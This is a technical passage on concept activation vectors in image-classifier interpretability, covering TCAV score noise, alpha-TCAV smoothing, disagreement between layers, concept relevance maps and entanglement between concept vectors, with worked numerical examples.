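The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose four zebra photographs have sensitivities of +0.01, +0.02, +0.01 and −3. Three are positive, so the score is 0.75, which suggests that the concept usually supports the class. But the average sensitivity is −0.74, because the concept barely affects three photographs and strongly counts against "zebra" in the fourth.

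The small values may have the wrong sign. The CAV comes from a limited number of examples, so each sensitivity includes some noise. If another random set lowered the first three sensitivities by 0.03, they would all become negative, and the score would fall from 0.75 to 0.

Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one, called α-TCAV:

$$\text{TCAV}_\alpha = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\big(\alpha\, S_{C,k,l}(x)\big).$$

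$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. It is 0.5 at zero, and approaches 0 for large negative values and 1 for large positive ones. With $\alpha$ = 1, the four photographs contribute 0.504, 0.508, 0.504 and 0.001, so the score is about 0.379. The three tiny sensitivities now count as almost neutral. Lowering each of them by 0.03 would reduce the score only to 0.370.

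The function $\Phi$ flattens at both ends, so a sensitivity of −300 would count about the same as one of −3. The α-TCAV score therefore still differs from an average effect.

### Why more examples may not help

One might expect the original score to settle down once the CAV comes from enough examples. In the model that Schnoor and colleagues use, the estimated sensitivity of one image follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$, the true sensitivity, and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples. The probability that the estimate is positive is

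$$P(S > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

If $\mu = 0.1\sigma$, the probability that the estimate is positive is 0.84 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 400, so the sign becomes reliable. If $\mu = 0$, the probability is 0.5 for every $N$. More examples bring the estimate closer to zero, but its sign is still random. The variance of the yes-or-no result stays at 0.25, the highest possible for any quantity between 0 and 1.

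Averaging over many images of the class does not necessarily remove this randomness, because all their sensitivities are computed with the same CAV. If 100 images have similar gradients and sensitivities near zero, a small change in the CAV can flip the sign of all 100 sensitivities together. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the CAVs became more stable as random examples were added, but the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off.

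They recommend dividing the random examples among several CAVs and averaging the resulting scores, as the original TCAV software does. Averaging $s$ independent scores with the same variance divides that variance by $s$. In their experiment, the average score became more stable as they split 2,000 random images into more subsets.

Schnoor and colleagues object that each CAV then has fewer examples and is noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. With $\mu = 0.1\sigma$, a single CAV with 400 examples gives an expected score of 0.98, but four CAVs with 100 examples each give 0.84. Averaging helps most when a concept has little effect, but it can understate a clear effect and even increase the variance.

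### Choosing α

A very large $\alpha$ brings back the original yes-or-no count, and a very small one turns every score into 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues derive two values between these extremes:

$$\alpha^\dagger = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}, \qquad \alpha^* = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{s-1}}.$$

The calibrated value, $\alpha^\dagger$, is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With this choice, $\Phi(\alpha S)$ is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior knowledge of the true sensitivity. The matching value, $\alpha^*$, gives the same expected score as averaging over $s$ CAVs, but with a single CAV trained on all the examples.

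The following figures come from applying their formulas to one image, with 400 examples and $s$ = 4.

| Method | No true effect: mean (variance) | $\mu = 0.1\sigma$: mean (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no count, one CAV | 0.50 (0.250) | 0.98 (0.022) |
| Average over four CAVs | 0.50 (0.063) | 0.84 (0.033) |
| α-TCAV with $\alpha^*$ | 0.50 (0.040) | 0.84 (0.017) |
| α-TCAV with $\alpha^\dagger$ | 0.50 (0.083) | 0.92 (0.017) |

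For a neutral concept, $\alpha^*$ reduces the variance by about a third compared with averaging. Schnoor and colleagues prove that $\alpha^*$ never has a higher variance than averaging, either for one image or for the whole class. The proof assumes normally distributed noise with a known covariance, but in practice the covariance has to be estimated.

The noise also differs between images, because each has its own gradient. They therefore estimate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the CAV once and use it to calculate the noise for each image:

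$$\tau_i^2 = z_i^\top \Sigma\, z_i, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right).$$

Here $z_i$ is the gradient for image $i$, $S_i$ is its sensitivity and $m$ is the number of images. Setting $\kappa = 1$ gives the calibrated score, and setting $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ matches the average over $s$ CAVs.

Calibration does not fully solve the problem of the four photographs, as their scores at different noise levels show. For simplicity, all four have the same noise here.

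| Standard deviation of the noise | $\alpha^\dagger$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.66 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.75 |

As the noise shrinks, the calibrated score returns to 0.75, because the three small sensitivities really are positive. This score correctly measures how often the concept raises the logit, but like the original score, it does not show the strong negative effect in the fourth photograph. Reporting the average sensitivity or the full list of sensitivities would show that effect. The score of 0.38 came from setting $\alpha$ to 1, which is the calibrated value only if the noise is large.

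### Tests of α-TCAV on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on a network that classifies bird species, using ten visual attributes and ten species. They computed each CAV from 40, 160 or 400 examples and repeated every calculation 250 times with new examples. The original count varied most between repetitions. The matching value $\alpha^*$ gave the most stable scores and was nearly as accurate as averaging over five CAVs. The concept rankings hardly changed, so smoothing mostly affected how certain the scores looked.

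Accuracy was measured against two reference CAVs for each attribute. The pooled reference was the difference between all examples with the attribute and all examples without it. It could partly reflect species, because some species have the attribute more often than others. The balanced reference compared birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaged the results. The calibrated value $\alpha^\dagger$ did best against the pooled reference, while $\alpha^*$ was more reliable against the balanced one.

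Adding examples sometimes made the smoothed scores slightly less accurate against the balanced reference. The extra examples reduced the noise in the CAV, but the CAV's direction still partly represented species. Smoothing therefore corrects for too few examples but not for a CAV that represents the wrong concept.

### Why layers disagree

A TCAV score belongs to one layer, and the user usually wants to know about the whole network. Nicolson and colleagues' proof that vectors in two layers rarely have the same effect starts from a simple condition. Let $f$ be the computation that turns activations $a$ in a lower layer into activations in a higher one. A vector $u$ in the lower layer has the same effect as a vector $v$ in the higher layer only if

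$$f(a + u) = f(a) + v \quad \text{for every } a.$$

This means that $f(a + u) - f(a)$ must be the same for every input. That is true if $f$ is linear, but most networks contain ReLU functions, which replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose $f$ is a single ReLU and $u = 1$. If $a = 2$, the output rises from 2 to 3, a change of 1. If $a = -0.5$, it rises from 0 to 0.5, and if $a = -3$, it stays at 0, so no single $v$ equals the change in all three cases.

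They also measured the mismatch for "striped" in a ResNet-50. The CAVs from two layers matched each other better than random vectors did, but some mismatch remained even after they adjusted the higher layer's vector to fit as closely as possible. They suspect that the layers represent different components of the concept.

The mismatch can reverse a conclusion. Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a synthetic dataset in which they control the shape, colour and texture of the four objects in each image. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although CAVs detected shapes with more than 93% accuracy in both. In their melanoma network, rulers seemed to count towards melanoma in one layer and against it in a later one. The CAVs from those two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage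 point, so there was no reason to prefer either on that basis.

To find out how common such conflicts are, they calculated a consistency score for each combination of concept and class:

$$\text{consistency} = |2p - 1|,$$

where $p$ is the fraction of layers whose TCAV score is above the null score. If all layers are on the same side, the result is 1. With four layers, a three-to-one split gives 0.5 and an even split gives 0.

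| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Combinations at or below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |
| Combinations at 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

On average, about 92% of layers agreed with the majority for Elements and 93% for ImageNet. Most conclusions therefore depend little on the layer, but for between one in seven and one in four, a substantial minority of layers disagreed. A user who tests only one layer can't tell whether their result is one of these. The measure ignores how far apart the scores are, so 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreement.

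### Combining the layers

One response is to build a single vector for all layers. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) compresses a concept's CAVs from different layers to the same length, aligns them and merges them with a small trained network. It then converts the merged vector back into a version for each layer and computes TCAV scores as usual. This greatly reduced how much the scores varied between layers in three image networks. It also lowered the high scores that irrelevant concepts, such as "dotted" for zebras, had received at some layers.

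The TCAV scores agree across layers partly because He and colleagues train the merging network to minimise their variance. A second term in the training objective keeps the new vectors close to the original ones, but it has a third of the weight of the variance term. Similar scores after this procedure are therefore weaker evidence than similar scores from CAVs computed separately. If the layers represent different aspects of a concept, the procedure also removes a difference the user might want to know about.

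### Using the penultimate layer

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, propose using one layer near the output to stand for the others. In many image classifiers, the penultimate layer averages each channel over the image, and a final linear step turns the averages into logits:

$$h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k .$$

The gradient of this logit is $w_k$ for every input, so the sensitivity is always $w_k \cdot v$. The TCAV score for a single CAV is therefore either 1 or 0, and one dot product replaces the calculation for each image. In tests on three image networks, this shortened the running time by 13% to 32%.

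Aslam and colleagues advise using this score for the last five layers, with the difference of means as the CAV. They support the advice with a measure of agreement between each layer $l$ and the penultimate layer $p$, averaged over a set of concepts $\mathcal{C}$:

$$A(l, p) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \big(1 - |\text{TCAV}_{c,l} - \text{TCAV}_{c,p}|\big).$$

They tested four networks on portraits, skin lesions, synthetic shapes, everyday photographs and online comments, and report that agreement was mostly above 0.75. That threshold is easier to reach than it looks, because agreement is already 0.5 when the penultimate score is 0 or 1 and the other layer's score is a neutral 0.5.

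Agreement was perfect for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 on the portraits, but much lower elsewhere. The following results are from a ResNet-50, for the concept "stripes" and several ImageNet animal classes.

| Layer, starting nearest the output | Difference of means | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 4.1 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 4.0 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 3.5 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 3.4 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Agreement at layer 4.2 is perfect because only averaging separates this layer from the penultimate one. Averaging is linear, so differences of means from the same examples must give the same answer in both. Layer 4.1 is the first informative comparison, and agreement there is only 0.66. By layer 3.4 it is well below 0.5, so layer 3.4 and the penultimate layer mostly gave opposite answers.

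This fits what Nicolson and colleagues found for stripes in another ResNet-50, where only a late layer showed an influence on "tiger" and "leopard". Other networks had isolated failures even close to the output. In a DenseNet trained on portraits, agreement was 0.20 in the last layer tested and 0.999 in the one before it. The penultimate layer can therefore represent neighbouring layers on some tasks, but the user has to compute those layers' scores to check.

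For ImageNet, Aslam and colleagues recommend the SVM because its scores agreed better across layers. But this agreement doesn't show that the vectors point in the right direction. An SVM's vectors can be wrong in the same way in several layers, for example because it gives weight to activations that only help cancel noise.

Their results support using the difference of means to reduce variation between runs. In a ResNet-50 trained on skin lesions, it lowered the average standard deviation of the TCAV scores from 0.27 to 0.11. They also studied the concept "necktie" for the class "not blonde", which should have a high score because people with blonde hair rarely wore neckties in the portraits. The difference of means gave a score of 1 in all 15 layers they tested across three networks. The SVM's scores ranged from 0.45 to 1, and three were not statistically significant. On the synthetic shapes,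 however, the SVM was slightly more stable in two of the three networks.

Nicolson and colleagues avoid the penultimate layer for the same reason that makes it fast. They want a score that summarises how sensitivity varies across the images of a class, and after the last nonlinear function it no longer varies. With the difference of means, the calculation reduces to something even simpler:

$$w_k \cdot (\bar a_+ - \bar a_-) = \bar h_{k,+} - \bar h_{k,-},$$

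where $\bar h_{k,+}$ and $\bar h_{k,-}$ are the average logits of the concept and non-concept examples. The score is 1 whenever the network gives the concept examples a higher average logit for the class, and the images of the class itself play no part. A "striped" set that consisted mainly of zebras would therefore score 1 for "zebra", even if the network recognised zebras entirely by their shape.

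## Locating a user-defined concept in a single prediction

A user can combine CRP and TCAV to find out whether and where stripes in a particular photograph helped classify it, by sending relevance backwards through a CAV instead of a channel. CRP alone locates only concepts that have their own channels, and TCAV alone scores a chosen concept without locating it.

### Splitting an activation along a CAV

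Let $a$ be a layer's activations for one input and $v$ a CAV of length 1. The activations split into a part along the CAV and a remainder:

$$a = (v\cdot a)\,v + \big(a - (v\cdot a)\,v\big).$$

The two parts add up to the original activations, so the split leaves the network's output unchanged. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) insert the split as a "virtual layer" that converts the activations into coordinates along chosen directions and back. The backward pass can then keep one coordinate's relevance and mask the others, as CRP does with channels.

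If the output near this input is linear, $h = g\cdot a$ with gradient $g$, the share that passes through the concept is

$$R_v = (g\cdot v)(v\cdot a).$$

For example, if $g = (2, 1)$ and the CAV is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $g\cdot v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. For the activation $a = (5, 0)$, $v\cdot a = 3$, so the part along the CAV is $3v = (1.8, 2.4)$ and the remainder is $(3.2, -2.4)$. The output is $g\cdot a = 10$. The concept part contributes $2\cdot 1.8 + 2.4 = 6$ and the remainder contributes 4.

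The formula also works with LRP in a nonlinear network. Chormai and colleagues replace $g$ with a vector of each activation's relevance divided by that activation. Drawing the map starts with distributing the concept's relevance among the layer's activations. Activation $i$ receives $a_i v_i (g\cdot v)$, which gives 6 and 0 in the example. Ordinary LRP then propagates these amounts down to the pixels.

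In a convolutional layer, the CAV can have one entry per channel, and the split applies separately at each position. If $v$ is the first channel alone, $(1, 0)$, the contribution is 2·5 = 10, the same relevance CRP would give that channel.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A second image has the activation (4, −3) and the same gradient. The model's output is 8 − 3 = 5, but $v\cdot a$ is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so no relevance passes through the concept.

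| Activation | Output | Sensitivity $g\cdot v$ | Amount of concept $v\cdot a$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 10 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Contribution is the part of the model's score for an image that came through the concept. These two images count equally toward the TCAV score because they have the same sensitivity, even though the concept contributed 60% of one image's score and none of the other's.

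A map can show positive and negative regions even when the total contribution is zero. In the second image, the two activations receive 4·0.6·2 = 4.8 and −3·0.8·2 = −4.8. If they respond to different parts of the photograph, the map has one strongly positive region and one equally strong negative region. The user therefore needs the total as well as the map, as with CRP.

The formula also uses zero activation as its baseline, but images without the concept can have a nonzero coordinate along the CAV. In the earlier example with striped images, the CAV was (1, 0) and the random images averaged (1, 2). An average random image has a "stripes" coordinate of 1, so the formula assigns stripes a contribution to its prediction whenever the sensitivity isn't zero. Comparing an image's contribution with those of the non-concept examples would show how much of that contribution is background.

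### Mapping where the concept is present

As with single channels, the backward pass can also start from the concept itself, here the coordinate $v\cdot a$, to show where the concept is present. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, do this by giving each activation a starting relevance of $a_i v_i$. They apply a threshold to the resulting heatmaps to make masks that outline rulers and band-aids in skin photographs and pacemakers in chest X-rays. The approach can't outline an artifact that has no location, such as a slight change in brightness from a particular scanner.

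This method does not use the gradient $g$, so it would highlight a pacemaker even if the pacemaker had no effect on the diagnosis. It is useful for finding the pacemaker but does not measure its influence.

### When several concepts overlap

Suppose the user tests a second concept with the CAV $u = (1, 0)$ on the first image. It contributes 10 and the first concept contributed 6, which adds up to 16, although the output is 10. The two vectors have a cosine of 0.6, so part of what lies along $v$ also lies along $u$, and adding the contributions counts that part twice.

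Perpendicular vectors avoid this. The vector $(0.8, -0.6)$ is perpendicular to $v$ and contributes 1·4 = 4, which brings the total to exactly 10. Chormai and colleagues prove the general result. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the whole layer, then $UU^\top$ is the identity, and

$$\sum_k (g\cdot u_k)(u_k\cdot a) = g^\top U U^\top a = g\cdot a .$$

CAVs for real concepts are rarely perpendicular, so making their contributions add up requires deciding how to divide the overlap between them. One way is to write the activation as a sum of multiples of the concept vectors and multiply each term by the gradient. Chormai and colleagues divide the overlap differently. They keep the coordinates $v\cdot a$ and $u\cdot a$ and adjust the sensitivities instead. The results for the first image follow.

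| Method | Concept $v$ | Concept $u$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept on its own | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Activation as a sum of multiples | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Adjusted sensitivities | 3.75 | 6.25 | 10 |

In the second row, $v$ receives 0 because (5, 0) is exactly five times $u$, but it received 6 when paired with a perpendicular vector. When contributions must add up to the total, a concept's share depends on which other concepts the user included, and adding one more can change every share.

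### Subspaces that account for the whole score

In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) use the sum-of-multiples approach but define each concept as a subspace, which may contain several directions. They cluster activations from many images and find the main directions of each cluster. The part of an activation that no concept covers is a remainder perpendicular to all of them. In the last hidden layer, where only linear steps follow, the contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up to the class logit, apart from a constant.

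For a photograph of a police van, the concepts seemed to correspond to windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The first two contributed most of the score, and only the remainder, mainly background, counted against the class. The method produces a presence map and a contribution map for each concept. Across ten classes, the presence maps had an average correlation of only 0.45 with the positive parts of the contribution maps, so one is a poor substitute for the other.

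Vielhaben and colleagues also tried forcing the subspaces to be perpendicular. They painted out each image's concepts in order of relevance and measured how fast accuracy fell. With perpendicular subspaces, accuracy dropped after the first concept was painted out and then leveled off, which suggests that this one concept covered the whole object. Training does not make a network store related things, such as the parts of an animal, in perpendicular directions.

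Chormai and colleagues keep the subspaces perpendicular but rotate them to maximise relevance to the class, with an objective that favours several distinct components. For the class "basketball", four subspaces separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. To test the method, they removed patches of the image in order of relevance within each component. A lower score means the class output fell faster. On a VGG-16, their subspaces scored 2.81, against 3.36 for groups of channels matched to labelled concepts and 4.07 for random subspaces. They did not compare their method with MCD, but the result suggests that keeping subspaces perpendicular does less harm when they are chosen by relevance.

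In the same study, the patch-removal score was 5.36 with a single direction, chosen for its relevance to the class, and 7.67 with the single most relevant channel.

These methods find the subspaces themselves, so the user has to name the concepts afterwards, as with CRP. Chormai and colleagues also tested vectors trained on labelled concepts in one scene classifier, using the adjusted sensitivities. These vectors scored 2.57, where lower is better, compared with 3.23 for random subspaces and 2.16 for subspaces chosen for relevance. A user who wants particular concepts may therefore have to accept an explanation that fits the network less well.

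### Maps from weighted channels

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, keep the user's own concepts and give up on adding contributions together. Their method has five steps:

1. Compute a CAV as a difference of means and average it over positions, which leaves one weight per channel.
2. At each position of the image, multiply the channels by these weights, add them up and set negative results to zero. This gives a presence map.
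3. Rescale the map so that 0 corresponds to typical values in the non-concept examples and 1 to typical values in the concept examples.
4. Calculate each activation's contribution to the class with Integrated Gradients, which multiplies the activation by its average gradient as all activations rise from zero to their actual values. Keep the positive contributions and scale them to a total between 0 and 1.
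5. Multiply these contributions by the positive channel weights and the presence map, and add up the result.

Step 3 addresses the zero-point problem, since an ordinary image without the concept should score close to 0. Step 5, however, weights the contributions rather than splitting the activation. In the two-activation example, scaling the largest channel weight to 1 changes the weights from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.75, 1). If (5, 0) belongs to the top class and its presence map equals 1, the concept gets 75% of the score, compared with 60% from the exact split. Because the method discards negative contributions, it can't show that a concept counted against a class.

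De Santis and colleagues tested the method on networks where they could check what the predictions depended on. They trained five small networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with a lettered tag added to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. They then put the wrong tag on every test image. If accuracy stayed high, the network relied more on the object than on the tag.

The concept contributions largely followed these results. In the fully tagged network, accuracy fell sharply, and the contribution of the "Z" tag for zebras was close to zero. That near-zero contribution was correct, because the network labelled anything without a "C" or "T" tag as a zebra. TCAV, however, gave high scores to both objects and tags in all the networks trained with tags, so it showed that the networks responded to both but not which mattered more.

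The method can also help explain a mistake. When a network classified an ox as a dalmatian, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

ConEx builds on this approach but finds the concepts automatically. GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow wing bar", and a segmentation model outlines them in the images. Elisha and colleagues keep attributes that appear in at least 15% of a class's images and pass a check on how much of the object they cover. They compute each CAV from 100 outlined segments with the concept and 100 with other concepts, masking the surroundings inside the network to keep the background out of the vector. CAVs from segments matched new examples of the concept better than CAVs from whole images, with an average cosine of 0.68 compared with 0.59.

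For each concept, ConEx multiplies a presence map by the LRP relevance of the channels, weighted by the CAV. To combine the concepts in one picture, it blanks out each concept's region and weights the concept by the relative fall in the class probability. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, gives a weight of 0.25.

Elisha and colleagues compared the combined maps with eight kinds of ordinary heatmap. They used a deletion test, which removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the class probability; lower scores are better. On a ResNet-50, ConEx scored 8.49 and the best alternative scored 9.53. The test somewhat favours ConEx because ConEx uses a similar deletion to set its weights. LRP seems to account for little of the gain. In a separate comparison, replacing it with the simpler Grad-CAM raised ConEx's score only from 8.34 to 8.92, while Grad-CAM alone scored 12.68.

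In a study, 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to the correct one of five candidates in 72% of cases with ConEx and 34% with MCD. They could pick up to three candidates, so random guessing would have succeeded more than 20% of the time.

### Maps for vision transformers

ConEx computes CAVs for vision transformers but does not produce local maps for them. Attention mixes information between patches, so a patch's activations in a late layer may represent content from elsewhere in the image.

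Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, draw such maps anyway, working from the input of the last attention layer. The network has a summary token that collects information from all the patches. They average its final representation over about 30 images of a concept to obtain a concept vector $l_c$, then measure the similarity of a new image's representation $l$ as $s = l\cdot l_c$. The score of patch $i$ is

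$$S_i = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial T_{ij}},$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the $j$-th activation of that patch's token. A positive score means that the patch makes the image more similar to the concept. Replacing $s$ with a class logit gives a map for the class. The user can put the two maps side by side, but neither isolates the part of the class score that passed through the concept.

The concept vector averages the concept examples without subtracting non-concept examples, so it includes whatever the concept examples share with images in general. The maps still distinguished concepts. The map for "hammer" highlighted the hammer but also the wooden handles of screwdrivers. In a photograph of an elephant, part of the trunk counted towards "zebra" and against "African elephant", perhaps because its wrinkles resemble stripes.

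Brocki and Chung checked the class maps by removing one patch at a time and measuring the change in the output. Their scores correlated with these changes at 0.44, compared with 0.34 for an earlier relevance method. Leave-one-out tests like this one are only a rough standard.

### Whether the maps fall on the concept

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested concept maps on bird photographs labeled with 112 attributes and the positions of 12 body parts. They studied post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which score an image along a set of CAVs and use a new linear layer to predict the class from these scores. A concept's contribution is its score times its weight for the class.

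Even in correctly classified images, the concept with the largest contribution was present only 55% of the time. For an American redstart with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat". Such a result can still be correct, because if "white throat" has a negative weight and a negative score, their product is positive and the absence of a white throat counts as evidence. The benchmark treats these cases as failures, and its figures don't show how often they occur.

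This problem affects the location test less. Aysel and colleagues weighted the channels by the CAV at each position, as in the second step of Visual-TCAV, and checked whether the centre of the relevant body part fell in the brightest region. The table compares the results for the top concept with those expected from a randomly placed region of the same size.

| Share of the image allowed | Random region | Top concept by contribution | Top concept by score alone |
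|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 8% | 13.3% | 14.9% |
| 1/4 | 25% | 33.4% | 39.2% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 59.0% | 54.5% |

Even when the maps were allowed to cover half the image, they missed the body part 41% of the time. The absence of concepts from some images explains little of this, because the top concept ranked by score alone was present in 84% of images and its maps were hardly better. The map for "grey leg" covered a whole nuthatch, and one for "blue crown" highlighted a leg.

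Aysel and colleagues blame the way attributes occur together, since every photograph of a grey leg also contains the rest of the bird. Using an SVM to compute the CAVs may have made the problem worse. They tested one network and one way of drawing maps, so their figures don't apply directly to Visual-TCAV or ConEx.

ConEx's segments should reduce the problem, but its main location test compares the combined map with the outline of the whole object, so a good result doesn't show that the "yellow beak" map falls on the beak. A test on synthetic birds with removable parts comes closer to checking this. It compares the heatmap total within each part to the drop in the logit when that part is removed. ConEx scored highest of the six methods, at 0.64, but 0.5 on this scale means no relationship, and 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28.

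## Checking that a concept is distinct from others

A CAV for "grey leg" that represents the whole bird is entangled. Nicolson and colleagues define entanglement using a CAV's score for an image, which is the dot product of the CAV and the image's activations. A CAV for one concept is entangled with a second concept if it also gives higher scores to images that contain the second concept than to images that don't.

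### How correlated examples bend a CAV

Suppose a layer has two activations. Concept A raises the first by 1 and concept B raises the second by 1, so the network represents them in perpendicular directions. A user collects examples of A, and B happens to appear in 90% of them but in only 10% of the non-concept examples. The first activation then averages 1 in the concept set and 0 in the other, and the second averages 0.9 and 0.1. The difference of means is

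$$(1 - 0,\ 0.9 - 0.1) = (1,\ 0.8),$$

or (0.78, 0.62) after scaling to length 1.

If the class logit depends only on B, its gradient is (0, 1), and the measured sensitivity to "A" is 0.62, although the true value is zero. A class that depended only on A would have a similar sensitivity of 0.78. The TCAV score is 1 in both cases because every image has the same positive sensitivity.

If B appears in a share $p$ of the concept examples and a share $q$ of the others, the false sensitivity is

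$$\frac{p-q}{\sqrt{1+(p-q)^2}}.$$

Only the gap between B's shares in the two sets matters. If B appears in half of each set, the vector is (1, 0) and the false sensitivity disappears. The same happens if B appears in 90% of both sets, which is often easier to arrange. For example, to test neckties, one can use portraits of men without neckties as the non-concept examples instead of searching for women who wear them.

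A user who can't collect new images can split the existing ones by whether they contain B, compare images with and without A in each part, and average the two differences. This also gives (1, 0), but it relies heavily on the rare combinations. With 30 examples in each set, only three concept examples lack B and three non-concept examples have it. If the activations for each combination of A and B have a total variance of 1, the variance of the vector rises from about 0.07 to 0.19. Both remedies require the user to know about B and have labels for it.

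Testing B as well doesn't show which concept the class depends on. If A appears in 90% of the examples of B and 10% of the other examples, B's vector is (0.8, 1). Its cosine with A's vector is 0.98, so a class that uses only B responds to both vectors. As Rane and colleagues explain, any method that examines one concept at a time attributes what the concepts share to both of them.

### Red triangles

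Nicolson and colleagues also used their Elements dataset to study entanglement. They trained the same small network on three versions:

- In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely.
- In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be green or blue.
- In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was.

The researchers computed several CAVs for each concept, each with different random images, and averaged the cosine similarities between them. The results form a matrix with one row and one column per concept. The diagonal shows how similar CAVs for the same concept are to each other, which is a baseline for the other entries. "Red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, a "red" CAV and a "triangle" CAV were almost as similar as two "red" CAVs.

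The researchers then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". With the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers. With the second, "red" had a high score too, although the correct label doesn't depend on colour.

Of the 5,000 test images for the second version, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network classified all of these correctly. A network that required red would have missed the green and blue ones. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network is unlikely to use red, and that the high score comes from the association between the vectors.

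This rules out red as a requirement, but the network could still use it as extra evidence. Suppose the logit for one object is

$$4\cdot\text{triangle} + 4\cdot\text{stripes} + 1\cdot\text{red} - 6,$$

where each property is 1 or 0, and the network reports the class if the result is positive. A green striped triangle scores 2 and a red one scores 3, so the network finds both. A red triangle without stripes scores −1 and a green striped square scores −2, so it rejects both. Its accuracy is perfect even though red raises the logit. Using red this way would even make sense in the second version, where a red object is always a triangle. Changing a striped triangle from green to red and comparing the logits would give a more direct answer.

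The example images may also have influenced the CAV's direction. For the "red" CAV, Nicolson and colleagues used images in which all four objects were red and had any shape the dataset allowed. In the second version of the dataset, red objects can only be triangles, so the CAV could have pointed partly towards triangles even if the network represented colour and shape separately.

Nicolson and colleagues also found negative similarities between the vectors for different colours. They interpret these as something the network has learned, with the "red" vector also representing "not blue" and "not green" because a red object can't be either. But the choice of examples could produce the same pattern. If three equally common colours have perpendicular directions, the red examples differ from random ones by (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) on average, and the green examples by (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3). The cosine between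 these vectors is −0.5. With six colours it is −0.2, which fits the weaker negative similarities they found when they used six. Using grey objects as the non-concept examples would avoid this effect.

### Beyond the similarity matrix

Similarities are harder to interpret with photographs. In an ImageNet network, the vector for "field" was closest to "grass" and "earth", as expected. The vector for "sidewalk" was closest to "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". The similarity to "hedge" is less obvious, but many of the examples show a hedge beside a path or road.

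Another check is to use one concept's CAV to score another concept's examples. If B's vector is a difference of means, this check is closely related to the cosine:

$$v_A\cdot(\bar a_{B+} - \bar a_{B-}) = \text{difference in average score between B's two sets}.$$

The left side is the cosine between the two vectors multiplied by their lengths. When the cosine is zero, A's vector gives B's two sets the same average score. Classifier weights don't have this property, so a user who computes CAVs with an SVM or logistic regression needs to run both checks.

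*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports this kind of test for linear classifiers trained on the middle layers of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Each classifier detected its own concept almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the others. When two concepts are values of the same property, such as two subject areas, the expected result is below chance, because a text with one value doesn't have the other.

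The second concept's examples also have to be balanced. In the example with A and B, 90% of B's images contain A, so they would score higher than the rest even with a perfect vector for A.

A third check is to examine the vector's mistakes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) collected a classifier's false positives, which are images it accepted although they lack the concept, and trained a second, deliberately misaligned vector on them. Comparing the two vectors showed that classifier CAVs often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. A user can also look through the false positives without training a second vector. If the "necktie" vector keeps accepting bearded men without neckties, its accuracy is partly due to beards.

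### Location as a hidden concept

In a convolutional layer, a CAV usually has a separate weight for every channel at every position, so it can also represent where the concept appeared in the examples. Suppose a layer has one "stripes" channel with two positions, left and right. If all the concept examples have stripes on the left, their average activation is (1, 0). If the non-concept examples average (0, 0), the CAV is (1, 0), which represents "stripes on the left". A class that depends on stripes on the right has the gradient (0, 1), so its sensitivity to this CAV is zero and the user would wrongly conclude that stripes don't matter. If half of the concept examples had stripes on each side, the CAV would be (0.71, 0.71) and the sensitivity would be 0.71.

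Nicolson and colleagues detect this problem with spatial norms. They put the CAV back into the shape of the layer and calculate the length of its part at each position:

$$S_{p,q} = \sqrt{\sum_d v_{p,q,d}^2}.$$

Here $p$ and $q$ give the position and $d$ runs over the channels. The result is a heatmap with one value per position. Regions with values near zero contribute almost nothing to the sensitivity.

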